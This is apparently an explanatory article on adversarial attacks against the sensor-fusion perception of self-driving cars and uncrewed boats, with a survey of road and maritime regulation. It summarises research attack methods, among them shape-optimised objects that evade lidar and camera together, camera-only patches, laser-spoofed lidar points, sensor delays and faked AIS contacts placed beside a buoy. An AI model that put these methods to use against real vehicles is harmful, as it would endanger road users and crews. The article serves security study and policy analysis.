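If the camera shows an empty lane and the radar shows an obstacle, a system with only those two sensors has no third opinion to settle the matter. The simplest designs accept every object that either sensor reports, or only the objects that both report. Let $m_c$ and $m_r$ be the probabilities that the camera and the radar miss a real object. If the misses are independent, the two designs miss it with probabilities

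$$P_{\text{either}}=m_c\,m_r,\qquad P_{\text{both}}=1-(1-m_c)(1-m_r)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a patch makes the camera miss a pedestrian 90% of the time and that the radar misses 5% of pedestrians anyway. A system that accepts a report from either sensor misses the pedestrian 4.5% of the time. One that requires both misses 90.5% of the time, slightly more than the camera alone. Requiring both works far better against appearing attacks, because a printed pattern cannot add a radar echo. Accepting every radar report might also make the car brake for echoes from bridges and metal drain covers on ordinary roads.

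### Raw data, features or finished detections

Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data, for example by projecting lidar points onto the camera image before a single network detects objects. In mid-level fusion, separate networks extract features from each sensor's data, and another network merges them. In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the system compares the resulting lists of objects.

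Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars, give a typical rule for late fusion. A lidar box $b_L$ and a camera box $b_C$ count as the same object if

$$\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(b_L),\,b_C\big)>\tau$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}$ draws the three-dimensional lidar box into the camera image and $\tau$ is a threshold. Apollo and Autoware.AI, which Cao and colleagues attacked, both use late fusion with fixed rules. Such rules let engineers replace one detector without retraining the other, and make errors easier to trace.

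In late fusion, a corrupted camera image can damage only the camera's list of detected objects, and the rule that combines the sensors' lists determines the outcome. In early and mid-level fusion, the network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor. If the camera was reliable throughout training, the network had no examples from which to learn to discount it, and corrupted camera features can outweigh correct lidar features.

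The matching rule also barely checks distance. Suppose the camera correctly finds a car 30 metres away, and the lidar detector reports a box of the same size at a different distance along the same line of sight. The box's height and width in the image are inversely proportional to its distance, so with a threshold of 0.5, the two boxes match if the lidar box is between about 21 and 42 metres away. In 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this kind of ambiguity in the "frustum attack", which uses laser pulses to create false lidar points. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, the attack needed no access to the detectors' parameters and compromised all eight detectors tested, including some that combined lidar with a camera.

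### One object that evades both sensors

A sticker hardly affects lidar, but a change in an object's shape affects both sensors at once. Cao and colleagues therefore started with a computer model of an ordinary traffic cone, bench or toy car and moved the points on its surface. In simplified form, they solved

$$\min_{S'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[c_{\text{lidar}}(t(S'))+c_{\text{camera}}(t(S'))\big]+\lambda\,L_r(S')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v'_i-v_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

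$S'$ is the altered object, and the two $c$ terms are the confidence scores from the lidar and camera detectors. $T$ is a set of random rotations and positions, as in expectation over transformation. $L_r$ penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print. The last condition stops any surface point $v_i$ from moving more than $\epsilon$, usually 2 centimetres, along any axis. The lidar detectors group points into cells before processing them. This step has no gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation.

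They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, because no rule for matching the two detectors' lists of objects can recover an object missing from both. They inserted each object into 100 recorded driving scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car. The attack succeeded in every scene with the cone and the bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with the toy car, depending on the pair of detectors. Random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. Smoothing the sensor data lowered the cone's success rate to 66%, and retraining the camera detector on attacked scenes lowered the bench's to 69%.

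The physical tests were more limited. A real lidar on a car detected a 75-centimetre printed object in 1 of 108 frames, but detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The researchers then lost access to the car, so they tested camera and lidar together on a cone less than a sixth of full size. The cone evaded both sensors at 18 of 20 positions, all corresponding to a distance of only 3 to 3.5 metres. In a simulator, Apollo drove into the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h but stopped for an ordinary cone every time.

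These results show that an attacker who knows both detectors can fool both sensors with one object. They are weaker evidence about large objects, because the researchers avoided cars as too hard to print. To hide a ship from radar this way, an attacker would have to reshape much of its hull and superstructure.

Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might make the attack harder but could not rule it out, because an object's shape also affects its radar echo. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2024 study in which researchers used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

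### When the lidar is right and the detector is wrong

An attacker may not need to alter the lidar data. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) asked whether a patch visible only to the camera could defeat a detector that also uses lidar. They considered this a hard test because lidar supplies most of the three-dimensional information and the camera has less influence on the result. For one group of models, they attached the patch to the target. In one example they show, the detector misses the vehicle carrying the patch.

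Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, measured the effects of colour and shape separately. They built a digital traffic cone from small flat discs, each with its own position, direction, colour and opacity. They generated both the camera image and the lidar points from this model and inserted them into nuScenes recordings. They attacked two mid-level fusion detectors, DeepInteraction and BEVFusion, with full access to both. They counted only positions where the detector's confidence in the cone was at least 0.3 before the attack, and an attack succeeded if that confidence fell below 0.3.

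| What the attacker changed | DeepInteraction | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, lidar data untouched | 100% | 22.9% |
| Shape only | 33.8% | 60.2% |
| Colour and shape | 100% | 80.7% |
| Shape only, by the method of Cao and colleagues | 72.5% | 3.0% |

New colours reduced DeepInteraction's average confidence in the cone from 0.54 to 0.03, even though the lidar data was unchanged. BEVFusion also uses camera and lidar data, but its confidence fell only from 0.44 to 0.37. How much protection lidar gives therefore depends on how the network learned to combine the two, which a buyer or inspector cannot tell from a list of sensors.

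The last row is not a fair test of the 2021 attack, because Cui and colleagues wrote their own version of it and used one shape for all scenes, whereas Cao and colleagues had run a separate search for each scene. All of these results come from digital cones, and nobody has yet printed one and placed it in front of real sensors.

Camera data can dominate radar in the same way. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues disturbed one sensor at a time in five models that combine camera and radar. They blurred or distorted the front camera's images, and deleted radar points, changed their distances or added false ones. None of these disturbances was computed to fool a particular model.

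Heavy blur reduced the mAP of one object detector, CRN, from 47.3% to 35.3%, and that of the other, RADIANT, from 36.3% to 27.2%. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered each detector's mAP by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers explain that these detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, the system may discard a valid radar echo from it.

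Blur may do more damage than the averages indicate. Under most kinds of disturbance, both detectors lost about a quarter of their score, and stronger disturbance hardly lowered it further. The researchers disturbed only the front camera of the car's six, so the detectors probably lost nearly everything in the front view, even with the radar intact, and got their remaining score from the other five cameras.

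Lidar can also be the dominant input. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues delayed one sensor's data without changing its content. If a lidar scans ten times a second and the gap to another car is closing at 20 metres per second, a delay of one scan puts that car 2 metres from where the camera shows it. A one-frame lidar delay cut mAP for cars by up to 88.5%. Tracking depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay cut a standard measure of tracking accuracy by 73%. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, so a printed pattern could not cause these delays.

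### The Plymouth fusion study

In a 2025 study, Walter and colleagues tested late fusion as a defence at sea, using recordings of the camera, radar and chart displays of *Bauza*, the uncrewed boat from their earlier attack tests. One YOLOv8 detector finds vessels in the camera image, a second finds echoes on the radar display, and a third finds the symbols that mark AIS reports. An AIS message already contains a vessel's position in digits, so reading it from a picture adds a weakness. An attacker who can alter the displayed image can use pixel attacks against radar and AIS as well.

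The system runs three checks on each contact, meaning each object that a detector reports. It checks whether the other sensors report a matching contact, whether the positions agree, and whether the sizes do. To compare positions, it uses a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix $H$ that maps points on one flat surface to points on another:

$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\ v\\ w\end{pmatrix}=H\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

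A contact at $(x,y)$ on the radar display should appear at $(u/w,\,v/w)$ in the camera image. This works reasonably well because the sea is nearly flat, but the true mapping changes as the boat rolls. The system allows for error by giving a higher probability to positions closer to the predicted point. For size, a simple trained classifier compares the length and width in the AIS report with the size of the radar echo, and should reject a buoy that is reported as an oil tanker.

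Each check then raises or lowers the detector's original confidence $C_0$ by a fixed amount:

$$C_{\text{final}}=\min\Big(\max\Big(C_0+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta_k s_k,\ 0\Big),\ 1\Big)$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the contact passes check $k$ and −1 if it fails, and the developer chooses each $\delta_k$. If every $\delta_k$ is 0.2, a contact that starts at 0.5 rises to 1 if it passes all three checks and falls to 0 if it fails all three. The paper's step-by-step version keeps the score between 0 and 1 after each check, which can change the result. If a contact starts at 0.9, passes two checks and then fails the third, the step-by-step version gives 0.8 and the formula gives 1. The system shows the score to a remote operator and does not block suspicious contacts.

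The table gives the mean squared difference between the confidence and the true value, which is 1 for a real vessel and 0 for a false one. Lower values are better.

| Test | Detectors alone | With fusion | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | not tested |
| Altered pixels, false radar and AIS contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch, false contact on camera | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
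| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | not tested |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | not tested |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | not tested |

An error of 0.254 in the patch test corresponds to a confidence of about 0.5 in a boat that does not exist. The patch affected only the camera, so neither radar nor AIS had a matching contact, and the penalties reduced the boat's score to zero. Any penalties that added up to more than the original score would also have reduced it to zero, so the perfect result depends on the penalty sizes the developers chose as well as on the quality of the checks.

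Fusion did less well when the attacker altered pixels to create false contacts on the radar and AIS displays together, perhaps because those contacts confirmed one another. JPEG compression left a smaller average error than fusion, but its results varied more from scene to scene. Walter and colleagues object that compression can also erase small, distant vessels. Their concern is reasonable, but they did not measure this loss, because their test on unattacked scenes did not include compression.

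Walter and colleagues' claim of "up to 100%" protection against spoofing applies to a single false contact. Fusion reduced the error by only 20% with three false contacts and by 29% with five. They attribute the improvement between three and five to the extra information available for checking. But five false contacts still left a large error, while one left none, because a lone contact has nothing to match and several give the system more chances to pair a false AIS report with a false echo.

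No attack in the table was adapted to the fusion rules. The altered pixels raised the scores of the radar and AIS detectors, and the patch raised the camera detector's score, but no attack was optimized to raise the final score. While testing a basic version of the rules, the researchers found that they could fool it by placing false AIS reports at the position of a buoy visible to both radar and camera. The size check addresses this if the AIS report describes a tanker, but an attacker could instead report a small yacht, which would match the buoy's echo better and might still make a ship change course.

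The study also leaves out hiding attacks, which are the greater danger for collision avoidance. If a patch hides a real boat from the camera, the radar still detects it, but the contact has no match from the camera. Under the rule above, the system could then lower its confidence in that contact, which would make the attack worse. The same could happen without an attack to a wooden boat with a weak radar echo and no AIS. In *Securing our oceans*, an article about the group's research, Tam concludes that combining radar, cameras and other sensors reduced errors and the risk of attack. The study's measurements support this for false contacts, but it did not test hidden boats.

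### How much harder an attack becomes

*AdvMTO* comes closest to measuring the difference, because it also attacked BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. Colour changes of up to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, hid the cone from BEVFormer in 85.5% of cases. Against BEVFusion, which adds lidar, the success rate was 22.9%, nearly three quarters lower, even though the attack could change colours by up to 0.40. But the success rate was 100% against DeepInteraction, which also uses lidar. The comparison is rough, since the three networks differ in more than their sensors.

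Also changing the cone's shape by up to 10 centimetres brought the success rate against BEVFusion back to 80.7%. For this attack, the attacker has to manufacture an object instead of printing a sheet of paper, and has to know how the detector handles both lidar and images. These requirements are a real obstacle for someone who wants to alter a road sign or another person's car, but a smaller one for someone who can leave their own object on the road.

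None of these studies estimates what the extra work would cost an attacker, and none tests an attack on a complete production vehicle with fused sensors. The shortage of published attacks is only weak evidence that such vehicles are safe. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that few had examined fusion. They also simulated an infrared laser aimed at the camera together with false lidar points, and report that the combination produced high-confidence detections of objects that weren't there.

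### Signs, lights and other things only a camera can read

Lidar or radar can expose a false object that has no body, such as a person projected onto the road or a poster of a car lying flat on the asphalt. Neither can check what is written on a real sign. Chen and colleagues note that only a camera can read traffic signs, identify lane markings and see the colour of a traffic light. (Lidar can pick out some lane markings, because fresh paint reflects more light than asphalt, but it cannot tell red from green.)

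When tape made a camera read a 35 mph sign as 85, a lidar would have correctly detected a flat plate on a post, but that would not have exposed the misreading. The same is true of the false signs that researchers printed as posters. A car with five kinds of sensor may still depend on its camera alone to read signs, so the protection has to come from the camera's own software or from information that does not come from a camera.

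A detailed map can supply some of that information. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when a sticker hides the sign from its detector. The car can also flag a detected speed limit that differs from the recorded one. But a map may lack a sign put up that morning for roadworks, and a car that always follows the map will ignore it. The map therefore protects the car only if it can override the camera in some cases but not all. A map also cannot show a traffic light's current colour. Some junctions broadcast the colour by radio, which would provide an independent check where the equipment exists and the car can verify the sender.

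Ships have a similar problem with the colours of buoys and with the lights that vessels show at night, which indicate, for example, whether a vessel is towing or unable to manoeuvre. Charts record the colours of buoys, and AIS can report a vessel's status if its crew has entered it correctly. None of the studies described here tests how much maps, charts or radio messages would help against an adversarial pattern.

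## 2021 to 2026: who relies on cameras and what the rules require

Tesla's early Autopilot cars had a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. In May 2021 the company stopped fitting the radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America, according to a statement quoted by Electrek. Nedelea (2022), in *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X*, reports that the Model S and Model X followed in mid-February 2022, which moved the whole range to cameras. Some older cars still contain a radar that service staff have unplugged, according to owners' forum posts reported by Teslarati, so an inspector cannot tell from the hardware alone which sensors a car's software uses.

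Tesla lost several safety endorsements after the change. Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from the affected cars, and that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to remove its highest award. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, stopped crediting the cars with four features, including automatic emergency braking. According to Nedelea, the Insurance Institute was satisfied after testing the camera-only cars. Such tests use ordinary targets, so they reveal little about how the cars respond to adversarial patterns.

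In 2021 *Tesla All-In For Computer Vision* called Tesla the only major maker of autonomous vehicles to rely solely on cameras. Motor Authority's *Tesla ditches radar, moves to Tesla Vision* contrasted it with Lucid and Volvo, which had both chosen lidar. Volvo later fitted lidar to its EX90 but dropped it for the 2026 model year. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, combines 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars. Tesla's robotaxi service, which opened in Austin in June 2025, relies on cameras. Early versions of Subaru's EyeSight driver-assistance system did without radar before Tesla did, using only a pair of forward-facing cameras.

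### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued since 2019 that lidar is expensive and unnecessary. The cost objection has weakened. Hesai, a large Chinese lidar maker, said in late 2024 that its next model would cost less than $200, although car makers must also install the unit and keep it clean and calibrated.

Tesla also wants large amounts of training data, which its customers' cars can supply. GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot* reported that the company removed radar from its higher-volume models first because they would quickly provide many miles of camera-only driving. More data should help with rare vehicles and unusual junctions, but it helps much less against adversarial patterns, because ordinary traffic contains almost none and an attacker can design a new one after training has finished.

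In the 2021 earnings call quoted by Teslarati, Musk compared a Tesla's eight cameras to eyes in the back of one's head and said that pure vision could make a car "dramatically safer than the average person". People also drive mainly by sight, but they can still read a stop sign that a sticker has hidden from a detector, so the comparison does not settle whether cameras are enough when someone is trying to fool them.

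In 2021, Tesla's Elon Musk argued that when radar and vision disagree, a car should believe vision because it is more precise. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave the example of a bridge. The radar could not measure height well, so it sometimes reported the bridge as a stationary object in the road, and the car slowed down unnecessarily. This is a real drawback of fusion, and experiments have shown that a badly designed fusion system can ignore the sensor that is right. But removing the radar also removes the echo from a vehicle that a pattern has hidden from the camera, and a disagreement between sensors may be the only warning of an attack.

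Safety investigations provide some evidence about dependence on cameras, but none about attacks. In February 2022 NHTSA began examining 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The complaints show that false braking continued after Tesla removed radar, but they cannot show whether the removal caused it. In October 2024 the agency opened an investigation into four crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. These natural corruptions affect all cameras facing the same way. Fog and dust would have affected radar less, but whether radar would have prevented any of the crashes depends on how the software would have used it.

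### What ships have to carry

International law requires large merchant ships to carry several kinds of sensor. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires radar on all passenger ships and on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's enclosed volume), and a second radar on ships of at least 3,000. It also requires AIS on all passenger ships, on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, and on cargo ships of at least 500 on domestic voyages.

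The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, amended the AIS rule in May 2026. According to ABS's *Brief* (2026), the change should take effect on 1 January 2028 and introduces VDES, a newer radio system, as an alternative to AIS. The VDES standard, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), includes a way to authenticate AIS messages. This should make it harder to fake a ship that doesn't exist, as the Plymouth researchers did in their spoofing tests, but a real ship could still report a false position.

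An autonomous navigation system on a vessel with radar doesn't necessarily check its camera against the radar. The international collision regulations (COLREG) go some way towards requiring this check. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and "all available means" appropriate to the circumstances. If a ship had a working radar but relied on its camera alone to judge whether the way was clear, that would be hard to defend under this rule. A small boat with only a camera has far fewer means available.

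Many uncrewed craft are far below the SOLAS size limits, so these carriage rules do not require them to have radar or AIS, though their owners can add either. *Bauza*, the boat in the Plymouth tests, relied on one front camera when its satellite link failed.

### Rules for road vehicles

UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, came into force in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. It requires a manufacturer to obtain a certificate for its system for managing cyber risks. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, put countermeasures in place and test that they work. Annex 5 lists threats to consider, but does not include adversarial examples. The closest entry covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor. A sticker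 on a stop sign arguably fits this description, but the regulation does not prescribe a test for it.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 suits countries, such as the United States, that write agreed standards into their own law. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and it was not yet in force in December 2026. The UN notified governments of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

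According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft requires manufacturers to have a safety management system that auditors can inspect and to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers must report serious occurrences, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

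None of these requirements is specific to adversarial examples. A manufacturer could include printed patterns among the hazards in its safety case. If it did not, an authority would have good grounds to ask why, because the benchmark is a "competent and careful" human driver, who would stop at a stop sign with stickers on it. But the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rules set no single performance figure.

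More detail may come from a proposed guidance document on how to interpret the rules, which is still a draft. A separate UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles and plans to submit it in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group responsible for the driving rules has asked for time to prepare amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

The EU's AI Act does name these attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion" and against poisoned training data. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but this duty does not apply yet, and it will not apply directly to most of the systems described here. The Act exempts products from most of its provisions if they fall under certain EU laws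 listed in Annex I, including those on approving motor vehicles and marine equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements, including Article 15, into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act can apply directly to AI safety components in recreational craft.

Printed adversarial patterns don't fit neatly into any one ISO standard for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, but a detector that misses a stickered sign may be working as built. ISO 21448 (2022) covers the limits of a working system, including a camera's trouble with glare, but leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. Under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), which covers attacks, engineers identify possible attacks and rate how feasible and harmful each would be, but the standard doesn't prescribe particular technical solutions.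 Whether a printed pattern is addressed therefore depends on the manufacturer's own analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on the safety of AI in vehicles and calls for a safety argument backed by evidence. None of the four sets a maximum success rate for adversarial attacks.

### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO's non-mandatory code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, took effect on 1 July 2026, as the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms. It covers cargo ships subject to SOLAS and excludes warships. The IMO invites governments to apply it to vessels under 500 gross tonnage "as far as practicable". The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

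The code's chapters on approval, system design, software, security and navigation do not mention adversarial examples, but several of their provisions could cover them. Systems should work under adverse conditions, and developers should address "vulnerabilities to external factors" in software. The risk assessment should consider foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once, and the safeguards should consist mainly of independent layers. The provision on independent layers is the closest the code comes to supporting a second kind of sensor. Because the code is technology-neutral, it does not specify that designers should check the camera against radar, although the ship must still comply with SOLAS and COLREG.

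The code also relies on a ship recognising when it has left the conditions it was designed for. The ship should then enter a predefined safe condition, called a fallback state. This works when a satellite link is lost or an engine fails. But a hiding attack may not trigger the fallback, because the detector keeps running and reports an empty sea in good weather.

The code calls for evidence from simulation and from tests of components, their integration and the whole system. The developer agrees the evaluation criteria with the administration of the country whose flag the ship flies. The aim is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but the code gives no figure for how often a detector may miss another vessel, whether or not that vessel has an adversarial pattern on its hull.

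### Why there is no agreed pass mark

Suppose an authority required a car to stop at each of 300 signs carrying patterns from a published set. If the trials were independent, passing would show with 95% confidence that the car fails on fewer than 1% of such signs. But the manufacturer could train the detector on that set, which might give little protection against other kinds of pattern, as Wu and colleagues found.

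The authority could instead pay specialists to design new attacks on each system. The result would depend on their skill, their time and whether the manufacturer gave them the detector's gradients. The car in the 2023 simulations would have passed a test that used the published stop-sign patterns and failed one that used the redesigned versions.

Regulators would also have to agree whether to count missed frames or missed stops, and a limit on missed stops would have to specify the speed, the braking and the other sensors. They could not base the limit on how often attacks occur, as they can with fog, because nobody has that figure.

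For now, authorities can reach different conclusions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an authority must share information on its assessment with the others before it grants its first approval under Regulation 155, and they then have 14 days to comment. It must do so again whenever it changes its methods or criteria. This sharing may bring national practice closer together over time. The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, but leaves others to propose the figures.
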